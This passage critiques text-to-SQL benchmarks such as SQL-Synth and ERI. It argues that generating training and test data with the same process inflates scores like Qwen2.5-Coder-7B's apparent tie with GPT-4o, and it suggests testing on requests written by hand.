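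Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on part of SQL-Synth and tested it on the rest, which used different databases. Its score rose from 74.52% to 85.12%. GPT-4o scored 85.05%, a difference of about six items out of 8,601, so the two models effectively tied. Training raised Qwen's score on UNION queries from 44% to 71%, but its score on statements that change a database's structure rose only from 70.4% to 71.4%.

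The same process generated the training and test sets, and each seed could produce up to 100 items on different databases. Matching GPT-4o with such a small model would be impressive on a test independent of the training data, but here only some of the gain is probably real skill with SQL. The rest may come from learning how the generator phrases requests, which patterns it reuses and which mistakes it makes in its answers. GPT-4o was not trained on these items, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

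In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one model on data generated from Spider examples and another on data generated from seed examples that a model had written from scratch. The first did significantly better on Spider's own tests. The researchers rightly see generating data from existing examples as a useful way to adapt a model to a particular setting. The result also suggests that a model scores better when its training data resembles the test, so part of a gain on SQL-Synth could disappear on requests from real users.

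ERI has a similar weakness. Its makers offer it for both training and testing. GPT-5 Mini wrote the items five at a time from the same prompt. The makers removed exact duplicates, but removing reworded ones was optional, so a test question could be a close variant of a training question.

Using one taxonomy for both sets also hides whatever the taxonomy leaves out. ByteDance's list, for example, has no category for CREATE statements. If neither set contains them, a model could fail every request for one and still score 85%. This could happen even if a different model wrote the test from the same list.

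The database company could safely train a model on thousands of generated updates if it tested the model on requests its own staff had written. The 59 updates it could write by hand would be enough for a rough test, as long as nobody used them to generate the training data.
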